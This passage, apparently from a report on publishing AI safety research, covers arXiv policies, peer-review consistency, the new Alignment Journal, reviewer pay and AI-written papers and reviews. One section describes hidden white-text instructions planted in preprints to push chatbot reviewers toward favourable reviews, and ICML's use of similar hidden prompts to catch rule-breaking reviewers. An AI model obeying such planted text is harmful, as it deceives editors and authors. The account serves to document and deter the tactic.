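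Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 1.0% in 2022 (48 of 4,998), 4.2% in 2024 (370 of 8,905) and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The share is a better guide than the raw count because the conferences grew more than fourfold. The increase is too large for a few misclassified papers to explain. Some of it may still come from researchers mentioning safety more often without being more interested in it, which is hard to distinguish with a classifier that uses only abstracts.

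Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, followed by training methods for alignment, with 457. Other topics are nearly absent. The classifier found nine papers on control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to), five on model organisms (models that researchers give a bad trait in order to study it) and two on the welfare of AI systems. The classifier gave each paper only one topic, so some work on control may be among the 53 papers on monitoring. Much of the rest appears in workshops, preprints and forum posts, which the count leaves out. A newcomer who read only conference papers, or only the Forum's list in 2021, would get a distorted picture of what safety researchers do.

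The compilers also searched the full texts for links to organisations, training programmes and funders dedicated to safety. They found such links in 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and in 150 of the 954 they could retrieve for 2026, or about 16%. Nine papers are too few for a meaningful starting percentage, and the search could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. But the 2026 figure is well below the average of about 26% for the whole period, so most of the recent growth seems to come from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. These researchers will be hard to reach through a forum that admits people by their reputation among insiders.

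### arXiv's rules on reviews and position papers

Most AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free preprint server founded in 1991. Its monthly submissions first passed 30,000 in March 2026, double the number in 2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Volunteer moderators check whether a submission is a scholarly article in the right subject, but not whether it is correct. A moderator of the section on language wrote in *Moderating principles* (2022) that for most papers "you know them when you see them", and began keeping notes on the harder cases to stay consistent.

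On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a view instead of reporting a new result. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and arXiv told 404 Media that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Language models had made such papers easy to produce, and the moderators had no time to judge them all.

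The rule is narrower than early headlines implied. 404 Media corrected its story, and The Decoder noted that ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, could still be posted without peer review. The rule was also not formally new. Moderators had accepted review articles and position papers at their discretion, and arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces among the content it usually rejects.

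Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested arXiv's reasoning. They used a language model to sort papers into reviews (including position papers) and ordinary research, then ran two detectors of machine-written text. One detector flagged 43% of computer science reviews in 2025, compared with 23% of other papers. But there are far more research papers than reviews, so they estimated about 26,800 machine-written research papers and 4,800 machine-written reviews. A ban on reviews alone therefore misses most machine-written papers.

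This criticism is limited because Elazar and Antoniak could see only the papers arXiv had posted, while the moderators complained about everything they received. The detector also flagged only 58% of the same papers when it was run on their full texts instead of their abstracts, so many authors may have used a language model only for the abstract.

Their evidence on which papers the rule affects most is more persuasive. Reviews and position papers make up 49% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society section but only 2.4% in Computer Vision. Among papers that the online library OpenAlex labels "safety research", a category broader than AI safety, the share is about 60%. These figures are upper limits on what arXiv might lose, since authors can still post such papers once a journal or conference has accepted them. Even so, the rule delays arguments about policy much more than new algorithms.

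Authors at universities may have other options. The Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford computer scientists to deposit their position papers and get a permanent identifier immediately, but it serves only Stanford scholars. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, is more open to outsiders. Explaining its AI policy, Cohen (2026) wrote that its moderators wanted to keep out machine-made "slop" while helping the many independent researchers who needed guidance on scholarly standards.

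Peer review may also filter out dissent. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a literature that readers know through an automatic summary, which reports the majority view. Suppose the leading AI system is wrong on some question and a share *s* of papers repeat its answer. The other papers are careful, and each is right with probability *q*. If reviewers accept all the papers that agree with the AI and a fraction *r* of those that disagree, the summary is right only when *s* is below 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)). With *q* at 90% and no review (*r* = 1), the summary is right if fewer than 44% of papers copy the AI. If reviewers reject half the papers that disagree, the limit falls to 26%. The model assumes a bias against dissent but does not demonstrate one, and most research papers still reach arXiv unreviewed. It applies best to position papers, whose purpose is often to disagree.

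### Endorsement and suspension

arXiv has long required first-time authors to have an endorsement, but a university email address used to be enough for most of them. From 10 December 2025 in mathematics, and from 21 January 2026 everywhere, newcomers to a subject have needed an established author in the field to vouch for them, unless they have already written a paper there. The aim was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, according to Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, as quoted by Library Learning Space (2026).

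Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, compared first-time submissions before and after the change. Relative to all submissions, they fell by about 13% overall, 21% in computer science and nearly half in economics and quantitative biology. Wang argues that the rule hurts most where researchers have few co-authors and so know few possible endorsers, but the figures fit this explanation poorly. First-time submissions in mathematics showed no clear drop by the same measure, even though mathematicians had the fewest co-authors, about 2.4 on average. The drop in quantitative biology was more than twice that in computer science, although researchers in the two fields had about the same number of co-authors.

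Wang also suggests that the missing biologists moved to bioRxiv, a server for biology, where daily submissions rose from 178 to 202. Some probably did, but they can explain only a small part of that rise, because the 24 extra papers are about 13 times the number of newcomers that arXiv's quantitative biology section lost each day. The fall in newcomers is real and large enough to matter, but we don't know whether arXiv lost good papers or junk.

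arXiv's endorsement requirement can keep independent researchers from posting their work there. *Open Letter* (2026) proposed that arXiv hold unendorsed papers for internal review. Its writer also asked for help on grounds of disability and, by the writer's account, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter appeared on Zenodo, a general repository that requires no endorsement but has far fewer regular readers in AI.

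In 2026 arXiv also began suspending authors for a year if they left obvious unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to papers that do not exist. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who helps to run arXiv, told Times Higher Education that these authors' later submissions would first have to be accepted by a peer-reviewed venue. But arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies only in some cases and usually ends after three reviewed papers. Since arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, everyone on a paper has reason to check its references.

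### Conference tracks for position papers

ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Reviewers judge whether the author supports the position well and whether it deserves discussion, and they can recommend accepting a paper they disagree with. Acceptance also meets arXiv's peer-review requirement for position papers, which arXiv has said workshop review generally will not meet.

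These tracks give policy arguments a respectable place in computer science, but they are slow. NeurIPS usually sets its deadline in May and ICML in January. An author who finishes a paper in June must wait seven months to submit it to ICML and about four more for a decision. By then, the law it discusses may have passed. At least one author must also register for the conference, and independent researchers often pay the fee themselves.

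### Who controls a venue

Researchers write, review and often edit a journal's papers without pay, but a publisher may own the journal's name and archive. In 2001 forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal, resigned, objecting that its publisher, Kluwer, charged high prices for access to work that could be distributed online almost for free. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who later became prominent voices on AI risk. They backed the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which charged neither readers nor authors and let authors keep their copyright.

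The move succeeded, and the new journal became one of the most respected in the field. A series that grew out of it now publishes ICML's proceedings. *Machine Learning* survived but lost its dominance. Although Kluwer owned the title, authors had wanted to publish there because of the editors' reputation. The editors also had a journal to move to, since the new one had started the year before.

In 2018 researchers tried to stop *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that Springer Nature had announced but not yet opened, and that would charge for access. Dietterich organised a pledge not to submit to it, review for it or edit it, and more than 3,000 people signed. The publisher replied that subscriptions spread the cost of a selective journal over many readers instead of charging it to a few authors.

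The journal launched in January 2019 anyway, and in its first year it published influential papers, including a survey of the world's AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues and Cynthia Rudin's argument against using unexplainable models for high-stakes decisions. A boycott works better when the venue depends on the people who join it. Most of the signatories already published at conferences, so their refusal did the journal little harm, while authors in medicine, ethics and the natural sciences valued the Nature name.

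arXiv left Cornell University on 1 July 2026 and became an independent non-profit under its own board, with Cornell and the Simons Foundation as founding members. Researchers who dislike its rules have no obvious replacement, because authors and readers each go where the other group already is.

### What trade books add

Two years before *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom set out some of the book's main arguments in a philosophy journal, where few people outside the subject saw them. Oxford University Press gave the book an editor, publicity and a place in ordinary bookshops. It reached a New York Times bestseller list, and Elon Musk recommended it to his followers on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

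Wide attention attracted critics whom the journal article had not. In 2016 Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI surveyed fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive, and he concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right about the survey, and Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

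*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was part of MIRI's turn to public outreach. Little, Brown published it in the United States, and it also became a New York Times bestseller. Yudkowsky and Soares had urged supporters to preorder the book because preorders help a book get onto the list, so its place there partly reflected how well they had organised people who already agreed with them. The reviews in national newspapers are better evidence that the argument reached other readers, though not that it persuaded them.

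Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the authors' argument relied on AI improving itself very suddenly, an assumption they did not properly defend. Max Harms of MIRI replied on LessWrong that the argument did not need a sudden jump. A printed book cannot include later exchanges like this one, and trade publishers do not normally send manuscripts to expert reviewers. The authors put further answers to objections on a companion website, but readers who want to weigh the argument still have to read the forums.

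### Matching work to a venue

| Kind of work | Where to start | Where to go next | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with a new result | Preprint server | Conference, with a short forum post | A first-time author needs an endorser, so ask early |
| Unfinished theory | Forum or workshop | Journal or conference, once it has survived criticism | Approval from people who already agree |
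| Policy argument | A repository that accepts position papers | Conference position track or policy journal | A decision that comes after the vote |
| Case for the general public | Essays and newsletters, to test the argument | Trade book | Errors that no expert has checked |

Some work belongs in two rows. A team that measures how often a model deceives its users, and then argues for a new law, can publish the measurements and the argument separately so that delays to the argument do not hold up the measurements. If the team keeps them together, it should state the new result plainly in the abstract. Elazar and Antoniak learned from a contact at arXiv that the first check for review and position papers covers only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides on anything it flags.

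## Reviewing safety research so that readers can rely on it

Most readers of a safety paper cannot repeat its experiments, so they take its acceptance by a journal or conference as a sign that someone competent has looked for mistakes. Reviewers rarely repeat the experiments either. They read the paper and judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the result matters, usually in a few hours and without pay. They can miss a well-hidden bug or an invented result.

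### From submission to publication

Suppose a university team submits a paper reporting that a new training method halves how often a chatbot deceives its users. A journal editor or conference chair first looks for reasons to reject it without review, which is called desk rejection. The publisher Frontiers automatically checks every submission for doctored images, plagiarism and suspicious references, which helps it filter out about 35% of papers before an editor sees them. That figure comes from the Alignment Journal, a new safety journal whose founders surveyed such tools before designing their own.

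Screening fails when an editor rejects work for being unfamiliar. Authors can often tell, because the rejection letter gives a reason that would fit almost any paper. Screening also fails when too much gets through and reviewers spend their time on hopeless papers. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Reviewer Guidelines*, written for conferences on language processing, ask reviewers to check again whether a paper deserves desk rejection, and whether they have the expertise and independence to judge it.

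The editor then has to find reviewers, which 75% of editors in a 2016 survey called the hardest part of their job. Large conferences use software that compares each submission with the reviewers' publications. The software often learns which topics are related from who cites whom, so it can miss an expert whose field uses other words for the same problem. The deception paper might go to someone who knows a great deal about training chatbots but has never considered that a model may behave well only while being tested. Badly matched reviewers summarise the paper and ask for one more benchmark without assessing the main argument.

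A reviewer can also be too close to the authors. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described "collusion rings" whose members arranged to review one another's papers and praised them. These problems are harder to police when a conference grows quickly. *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process* (2026) describes a neural networks conference that received 5,526 papers, about twice as many as the previous edition, and used 7,877 reviewers, about three times as many. At least about two thirds of those reviewers had not reviewed for the previous edition.

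Once the reviews are in, the authors reply and the reviewers discuss the paper in confidence. Confidentiality matters for safety research because a junior reviewer may hope to work for the company whose model the paper criticises or praises. It also protects lazy reviewers, since nobody outside learns who they were. In November 2025 a bug in OpenReview, the software behind most large AI conferences, exposed reviewers' names. ICLR responded by restoring its pre-discussion scores and giving papers to new area chairs, who oversee each paper's review. A less visible failure occurs when a reviewer changes a score after the authors' reply without giving a reason.

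The editor or area chair then decides, but the scores are hard to compare because some reviewers are harsher than others. A 5 for the deception paper from a reviewer who averages 4 is more favourable than a 6 from one who averages 7. The IJCNN organisers experimented with a calibrated score that removes this bias. Any such correction has to distinguish a harsh reviewer from one who happened to receive weak papers, which is difficult when each reviewer handles only a few.

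Readers usually learn only that a paper was accepted. Reviewers may have accepted a paper on deception reluctantly because it tested only one chatbot, but a journalist or a minister's adviser sees the same word, "accepted", that they would see for a paper everyone admired. ICLR publishes its reviews, but readers have to work through a long discussion, and the authors' answer to the main objection may come at the very end.

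### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, measured how much acceptance depends on who reviews a paper. They sent 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two separate committees. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
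| Expected disagreement if both had drawn lots | 39% | 35% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | about 50% | about 51% |

The third row shows how often two committees would disagree if they accepted papers at random. If each accepts a share *a* of papers, they disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them. In 2021 each accepted about 23%, so they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or 35%, of papers by chance. Real review reduced this by only about a third, and it did no better in 2014, when the conference was much smaller.

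Acceptance is still evidence of a paper's quality. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected. But roughly half the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS repeated its review with different people. The 2021 chairs also found that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary, so a low acceptance rate is a poor guide to how much a reader can rely on each paper.

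Resubmission makes acceptance an even weaker sign of quality. If a mediocre paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference, and the decisions are independent, it has a 58% chance of getting into at least one of three. Readers seldom hear about the rejections.

Reviewers often agree that a paper is sound but disagree about whether it is important, so these results do not mean that half of accepted papers are wrong. Two committees can also miss the same error, so their agreement does not prove a paper right. When Cortes and Lawrence looked at citations about seven years later, reviewers' scores did not predict which accepted papers had become influential, but they helped predict the fate of rejected ones. Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Acceptance is a reason to read the deception result, but a second team getting the same result on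 another model would be a much stronger reason to rely on it.

### Impact statements, ethics review and checklists

Reviewers traditionally asked whether work was sound and interesting, and seldom considered how it might affect people. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and consequences for society. Reviewers could also flag ethical problems. That year the chairs sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds.

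Two studies examined the statements. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample and found that the statements varied a great deal in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers, compared how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits, and concluded that NeurIPS had needed clearer guidance and better incentives. The requirement got thousands of researchers to write about consequences, many for the first time. Neither study could show whether anyone had changed an experiment as a result, and most authors wrote their statement after finishing the work.

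NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors say whether they have described the limits of their work, discussed possible harms, reported error bars and supplied code, and they may answer "no" if they explain why. Ethics reviewers still advise on papers that reviewers flag. A checklist is easier to fill in and to compare across papers, but it also makes it easier for authors to answer the question about harms without thinking about them.

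The checklist grew partly out of a programme on reproducibility that Joelle Pineau led at NeurIPS in 2019. The programme combined a list of questions about methods, a policy encouraging authors to submit code, and a challenge in which other researchers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Under half of accepted papers came with code in 2018, and about three quarters did in 2019. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because researchers were already sharing more code, but the programme had no control group to show how much. Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge examined 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences and found that authors reported more about their methods after the checklist was introduced. But authors promised to release their code for only 46% of submissions.

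Checklists depend on honest answers. At NeurIPS in 2024, researchers tested an AI assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. More than 70% of the authors who responded found it useful, but the researchers also showed that an author could fool it with made-up justifications.

There is better evidence that ethics review can change what researchers do when it happens before projects receive funding. At Stanford University, a funding programme for AI research released money only after a panel had discussed each project's risks to society with its team. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design. This is self-reported evidence from one university, but it supports the Partnership on AI's advice to review consequences early in a project.

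### The Alignment Journal

Safety theory has long lacked a suitable place for careful review. Machine learning conferences favour measurable improvements, ordinary journals are slow and often have no editor who knows the subject, and forum readers give close attention to popular posts and little to the rest. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, and Jess Riedel proposed a journal to fill the gap. The two, who are its managing editors, admitted that it could fail by becoming a "status-chasing bottleneck" or wasting researchers' time.

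The founders of *The Alignment Journal* had hoped to take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They began by inviting selected authors, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could submit. The journal's homepage that day listed papers under review, including one on whether a panel of untrustworthy AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions. The first four papers listed still needed more reviewers, and the journal had not announced any published papers.

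The Alignment Journal publishes work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI. A paper's main claim must matter in a way that "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The deception paper would fail this test if it reported only that the method worked on one chatbot. It might pass if the team proved under what conditions the method must work and used the chatbot to check the proof. The editors also want negative results, such as impossibility theorems and refutations of published claims.

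Editors decide whether to accept a paper based on its correctness, insight and value. Correctness includes stating caveats as prominently as they deserve, in the abstract if they are serious. Insight means a better understanding of intelligent systems in principle, and a higher benchmark score does not usually count. To be valuable, a paper must be the most useful thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. A good synthesis of known results can qualify.

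**Exclusions.** The journal is currently unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction, cognitive science, security engineering, or the ethics, governance and social effects of AI. Editors will also desk-reject these common kinds of paper:

- interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of models' abilities or tendencies without a conceptual advance
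- new benchmarks and datasets
- training methods judged mainly by performance
- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory
- position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without deep synthesis.

These rules keep the journal small enough for its editors to judge what they receive, but they also exclude much safety research, since interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main AI conferences. When a reader asked whether the journal would publish replications of experiments, the founders said not yet, because they wanted a narrow, theoretical start. One of them also thought replication mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. That view is questionable in safety research, where a company may rely on a single experiment to decide whether a model is fit to release.

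**Editors.** Eight senior editors decide on papers and policy, by consensus until they adopt a formal system. They are Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. For most papers they recruit an "action editor" to run the review. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, Scott Aaronson and the 2026 Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, can watch the process but do not normally handle papers. Any of them may agree to hear complaints against editors. Van Roy also leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Tsimerman works at OpenAI. Such links help a journal reach researchers inside companies, but they make rules on conflicts of interest important, and the founders' published plans did not settle those rules.

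**Funding.** The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave money, and NTT Research gave in-kind support. The journal is a project of the non-profit Principles of Intelligence and expects to become independent. A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of making their kind of research more prestigious. One founder replied that the risk of bias, and the appearance of it, would outweigh the benefit. He was more open to gifts from individual employees, although staff who own shares in an AI company may have interests similar to the company's.

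### What readers of the journal learn

The journal plans to publish each accepted paper with a second abstract written by a reviewer, which it now calls a review summary. The summary describes what the paper contributes, what it assumes, how it relates to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. The founders first tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference in Berkeley. Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) describes the conference's journal, whose first issue contained nine papers.

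The ODYSSEY instructions suggested 150 to 500 words and asked reviewers to describe a defect instead of calling something weak. One reviewer wrote that the main result of a paper on random neural networks was "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Daniel Herrmann warned readers of a paper by Abram Demski on decision theory that its theorems "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny". Both papers had been accepted, and a reader who saw only the authors' abstracts would have missed both warnings. At the new journal, reviewers should also say when authors have not shared the code or data that others need.

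Authors cannot rewrite this summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors fail to agree on the summary's wording. An editor who wants to keep a good paper therefore has some reason to soften a criticism. The founders expected conflict over the summaries at ODYSSEY but saw very little.

The Alignment Journal plans to make review semi-confidential, though it calls the plan tentative. Reviewers know who the authors are, because authors must normally post a preprint first, except for types of paper that the usual server refuses. The journal withholds reviewers' names from authors during review and, by default, reveals them if it accepts the paper. If it rejects the paper, the names stay hidden, but the authors may publish their exchange with the reviewers. The founders concede that a reviewer could still get a good paper rejected unfairly without being named.

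Submissions appear on the journal's site during review so that researchers can volunteer to review them. This could attract people with a stake in a paper, including an author's friends and rivals, so editors have to check each volunteer. Outsiders can also work out which papers the journal rejected. Some authors dislike that, although some conferences already make their rejections public.

### Paying reviewers

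The founders want to pay reviewers because thorough reviewing takes time that nobody rewards. They suggested this starting point:

- $100 plus $20 a page, leaving out appendices
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

A reviewer earns $500 for a standard review of a 20-page paper ($100 plus $20 per page), and $600 if it arrives a week early. For an excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early and with the abstract, the reviewer earns $1,500, which is double the $500 plus $100 for each week early and $300 for the abstract.

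For this paper, an excellent review adds $500 and finishing a week sooner adds only $100, so a reviewer who needs another week to do the job properly should take it. Speed matters relatively more for short papers. An excellent review of a 5-page paper adds $200, the same as finishing two weeks sooner. The founders could correct this by scaling the speed bonus with length as well.

ODYSSEY offered lower rates of $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, plus the abstract, this came to about $850 a paper. With the same number of reviews, half of them excellent and all a week early, the new schedule would cost $2,425 for a 20-page paper. The founders consider about $3,000 reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. The journal states on its homepage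 that it pays reviewers, with a bonus for being early, but does not list rates there.

They have also published a list of objections to their own scheme.

| Objection | Founders' reply |
|---|---|
| Money may replace the goodwill that makes people review | Treat payment as an experiment and drop it if it backfires |
| Paying by the page may lead editors to favour short papers | This is partly right, because long papers take more work, and caps can deal with extreme cases |
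| Government staff and some foreign students may not accept pay | Let them direct it to a charity, though this is a weaker incentive |
| Editors may reward their friends, or reviewers may dispute their grades | Acknowledged as a risk, with no specific remedy yet |
| Outsiders may see researchers pocketing charitable money | Also acknowledged; the public reviewer abstract gives donors something for it |

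The worry about goodwill has a well-known precedent. When Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. ODYSSEY does not settle whether reviewers react like this. Its reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow with later replies. The conference deadline may explain the prompt reports, and when the founders described the trial, they had not paid or surveyed the reviewers.

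Medicine and biology have better evidence on paying reviewers. The journal *Critical Care Medicine* alternated two-week periods in which it offered reviewers $250 with periods in which it offered nothing, a design described at the Peer Review Congress. Invitations that offered money led to a completed review about eight percentage points more often, and the reviews arrived a day sooner, with no clear change in quality. *Biology Open* paid £220 a report and required it within four days. First decisions then took 4.6 working days on average, instead of 38 days, and the editors thought quality had held up. The strict deadline may have sped up decisions as much as the money did. At a journal that reviews 1,000 papers a year with three reviewers each, paying $250 a review would cost $750,000 a year, so payment suits a small, well-funded journal better than NeurIPS.

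Paying reviewers also makes junk submissions more expensive, since each bad paper that reaches them costs hundreds of dollars. One reader suggested that authors stake money and lose it if reviewers judge their paper worthless. A founder liked the idea but feared that university administrators would object. Another commenter pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that charges about $700 and waives the fee for anyone who asks. Bad papers have not overwhelmed the journal because its editors reject them early.

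### AI-written papers and reviews

Language models have made papers much easier to write, but a good review still takes an expert's time. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported more than 100 references to non-existent works in about 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted the year before. The reviewers evidently had not looked those references up. Reviewers who sign *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly machine-written, because they can no longer assume that the claims reflect the authors' own judgment. They admit that the prose is an imperfect sign, and a careful author who uses a model because they write English poorly may have their paper declined.

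Reviewers also use AI tools. Pangram, another detection company, classified 21% of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but the share is too large to dismiss. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) reported that PREreview, a site where people publish reviews of preprints, had found undeclared AI-written reviews and people posting several declared ones in quick succession. PREreview expects people to author every review but wants a non-punitive policy.

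Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers who rely on chatbots. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints containing instructions for chatbots to give a favourable review, hidden in white or tiny text. One author defended this as a way to catch lazy reviewers.

In 2026 ICML used a similar trick to enforce its rules on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned them, while policy B let reviewers use one to understand a paper or polish their prose but not to form a judgment. ICML matched authors and reviewers by their stated preferences. In surveys, about 40% of reviewers had strongly preferred A and about 30% B. ICML put hidden instructions in the papers that would lead a chatbot to insert telltale phrases into a review. It then rejected nearly 500 papers by authors who had broken policy A while reviewing other people's work. The method catches only reviewers who upload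 the whole file and don't read the result carefully, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large general AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one review labelled as AI-written, with no score or recommendation. The reviews took under 24 hours and cost less than $1 a paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs, who rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to +2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for finding technical errors, their largest advantage, and 0.38 points lower for keeping minor problems in proportion. They also made more technical errors of their own.

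Among the reviewers who answered, 46.6% said the AI had caught problems people would struggle to find, and 49.4% said it had missed problems people would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. In their comments, participants complained most about the AI's weak judgment of novelty and importance. These are opinions from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews were machine-written. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers did, perhaps because the AI had no power to reject their papers.

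Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on opinion. They used a language model to insert errors into 120 accepted papers, making 783 altered versions, and counted how many errors the AI reviewer reported. Their system, which reviewed each paper in several stages, found 21 percentage points more of the errors than a model given a single instruction did. The test did not include human reviewers, so it cannot show whether the system outperforms them. The models have improved since the pilot.

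ICLR had tested a more modest use of AI in 2025, which left the verdict on each paper to people. An AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, for instance where a comment was vague or the paper already answered it. According to the Alignment Journal, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was the revised one preferred it 89% of the time. Because the reviews were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence than the AAAI survey.

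Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu propose that AI arbitrate between authors and reviewers. They argue that judging an argument after both sides have made their case is much easier than reviewing a paper from scratch. They tested this on only one paper, which ICLR had rejected, and that is far too little evidence to justify relying on AI arbitration. The Alignment Journal's founders find the idea promising for disputes about facts but less promising for disputes about importance.

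The journal will let authors and reviewers use AI freely and hold them responsible for what they submit. Editors plan to use AI to find errors they can check themselves, such as a faulty step in a proof. If the journal buys a specialised AI report on a paper, reviewers will see it only after submitting their own reviews, so that it does not shape their first opinion.

AI reviewing poses an extra problem for safety research, because a developer's model might judge criticism of that developer too kindly or too harshly, and nobody would notice from one review. OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI's pilot, and many safety papers examine models from OpenAI and its competitors. A venue can reduce the risk by reviewing such papers with models from at least two developers, naming those models to readers, and asking a human reviewer to check any point on which the models' reviews differ.

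## Reaching agreement across disciplines, companies and countries

Peer reviewers usually come from an author's own field, so a paper can pass review without anyone from a neighbouring field having read it. In AI, researchers have closely studied the boundary between safety researchers, who mostly try to keep highly capable systems under control, and AI ethics researchers, who study the harm that AI does to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Other boundaries run between rival companies and between China and the United States. People on either side of a boundary may disagree, or they may never work together, and these two problems need different remedies.

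### How to detect a split

Researchers can look for a split between AI safety and AI ethics by checking who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, and each author by combining the scores of their papers. Then they linked any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

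They found that 83.1% of ties joined two authors from the same camp. The share was lower among the ties involving each camp, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a tie between camps is counted in both camps' figures but only once in the total. Suppose, for example, that five ties join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers and two cross between the camps. Eight of the ten ties (80%) stay within a camp. Of the seven ties that involve a safety researcher, five (71%) stay within safety, and of the five that involve an ethics researcher, three (60%) stay within ethics.

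Such a percentage means little without a comparison to chance. If 90% of authors belonged to one camp and everyone chose co-authors at random, 82% of ties would still be within a camp. The camps in Roytburg and Miller's network are similar in size, so only about half of random ties would be within a camp.

The true separation is probably smaller than the gap between a half and 83.1% suggests. An author's camp depends on the same papers that create the ties, so two people who have only written with each other will always be in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the camp labels at random, but this does not remove the effect. About half the researchers in the network had a mixed score because they matched keywords from both lists. The three percentages fit a count with only two camps, so these researchers must have been left out or assigned to a side, and the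 83.1% figure does not show them as a separate group.

Another of their results is more modest but easier to interpret. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were random.

Roytburg and Miller also tested how much the link between the fields depended on the best-connected authors. When they removed the top 100 of 4,564 authors, the share of ties within a camp rose to 85.8%, and when they removed the top 400, it rose to 90.7%. They also found that 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps ran through 1% of authors. They conclude that contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people, but the 58% figure was already 52.9% with random labels. Any network with a few very prolific authors looks fragile by this measure, so most of the 58% is not specific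 to safety and ethics.

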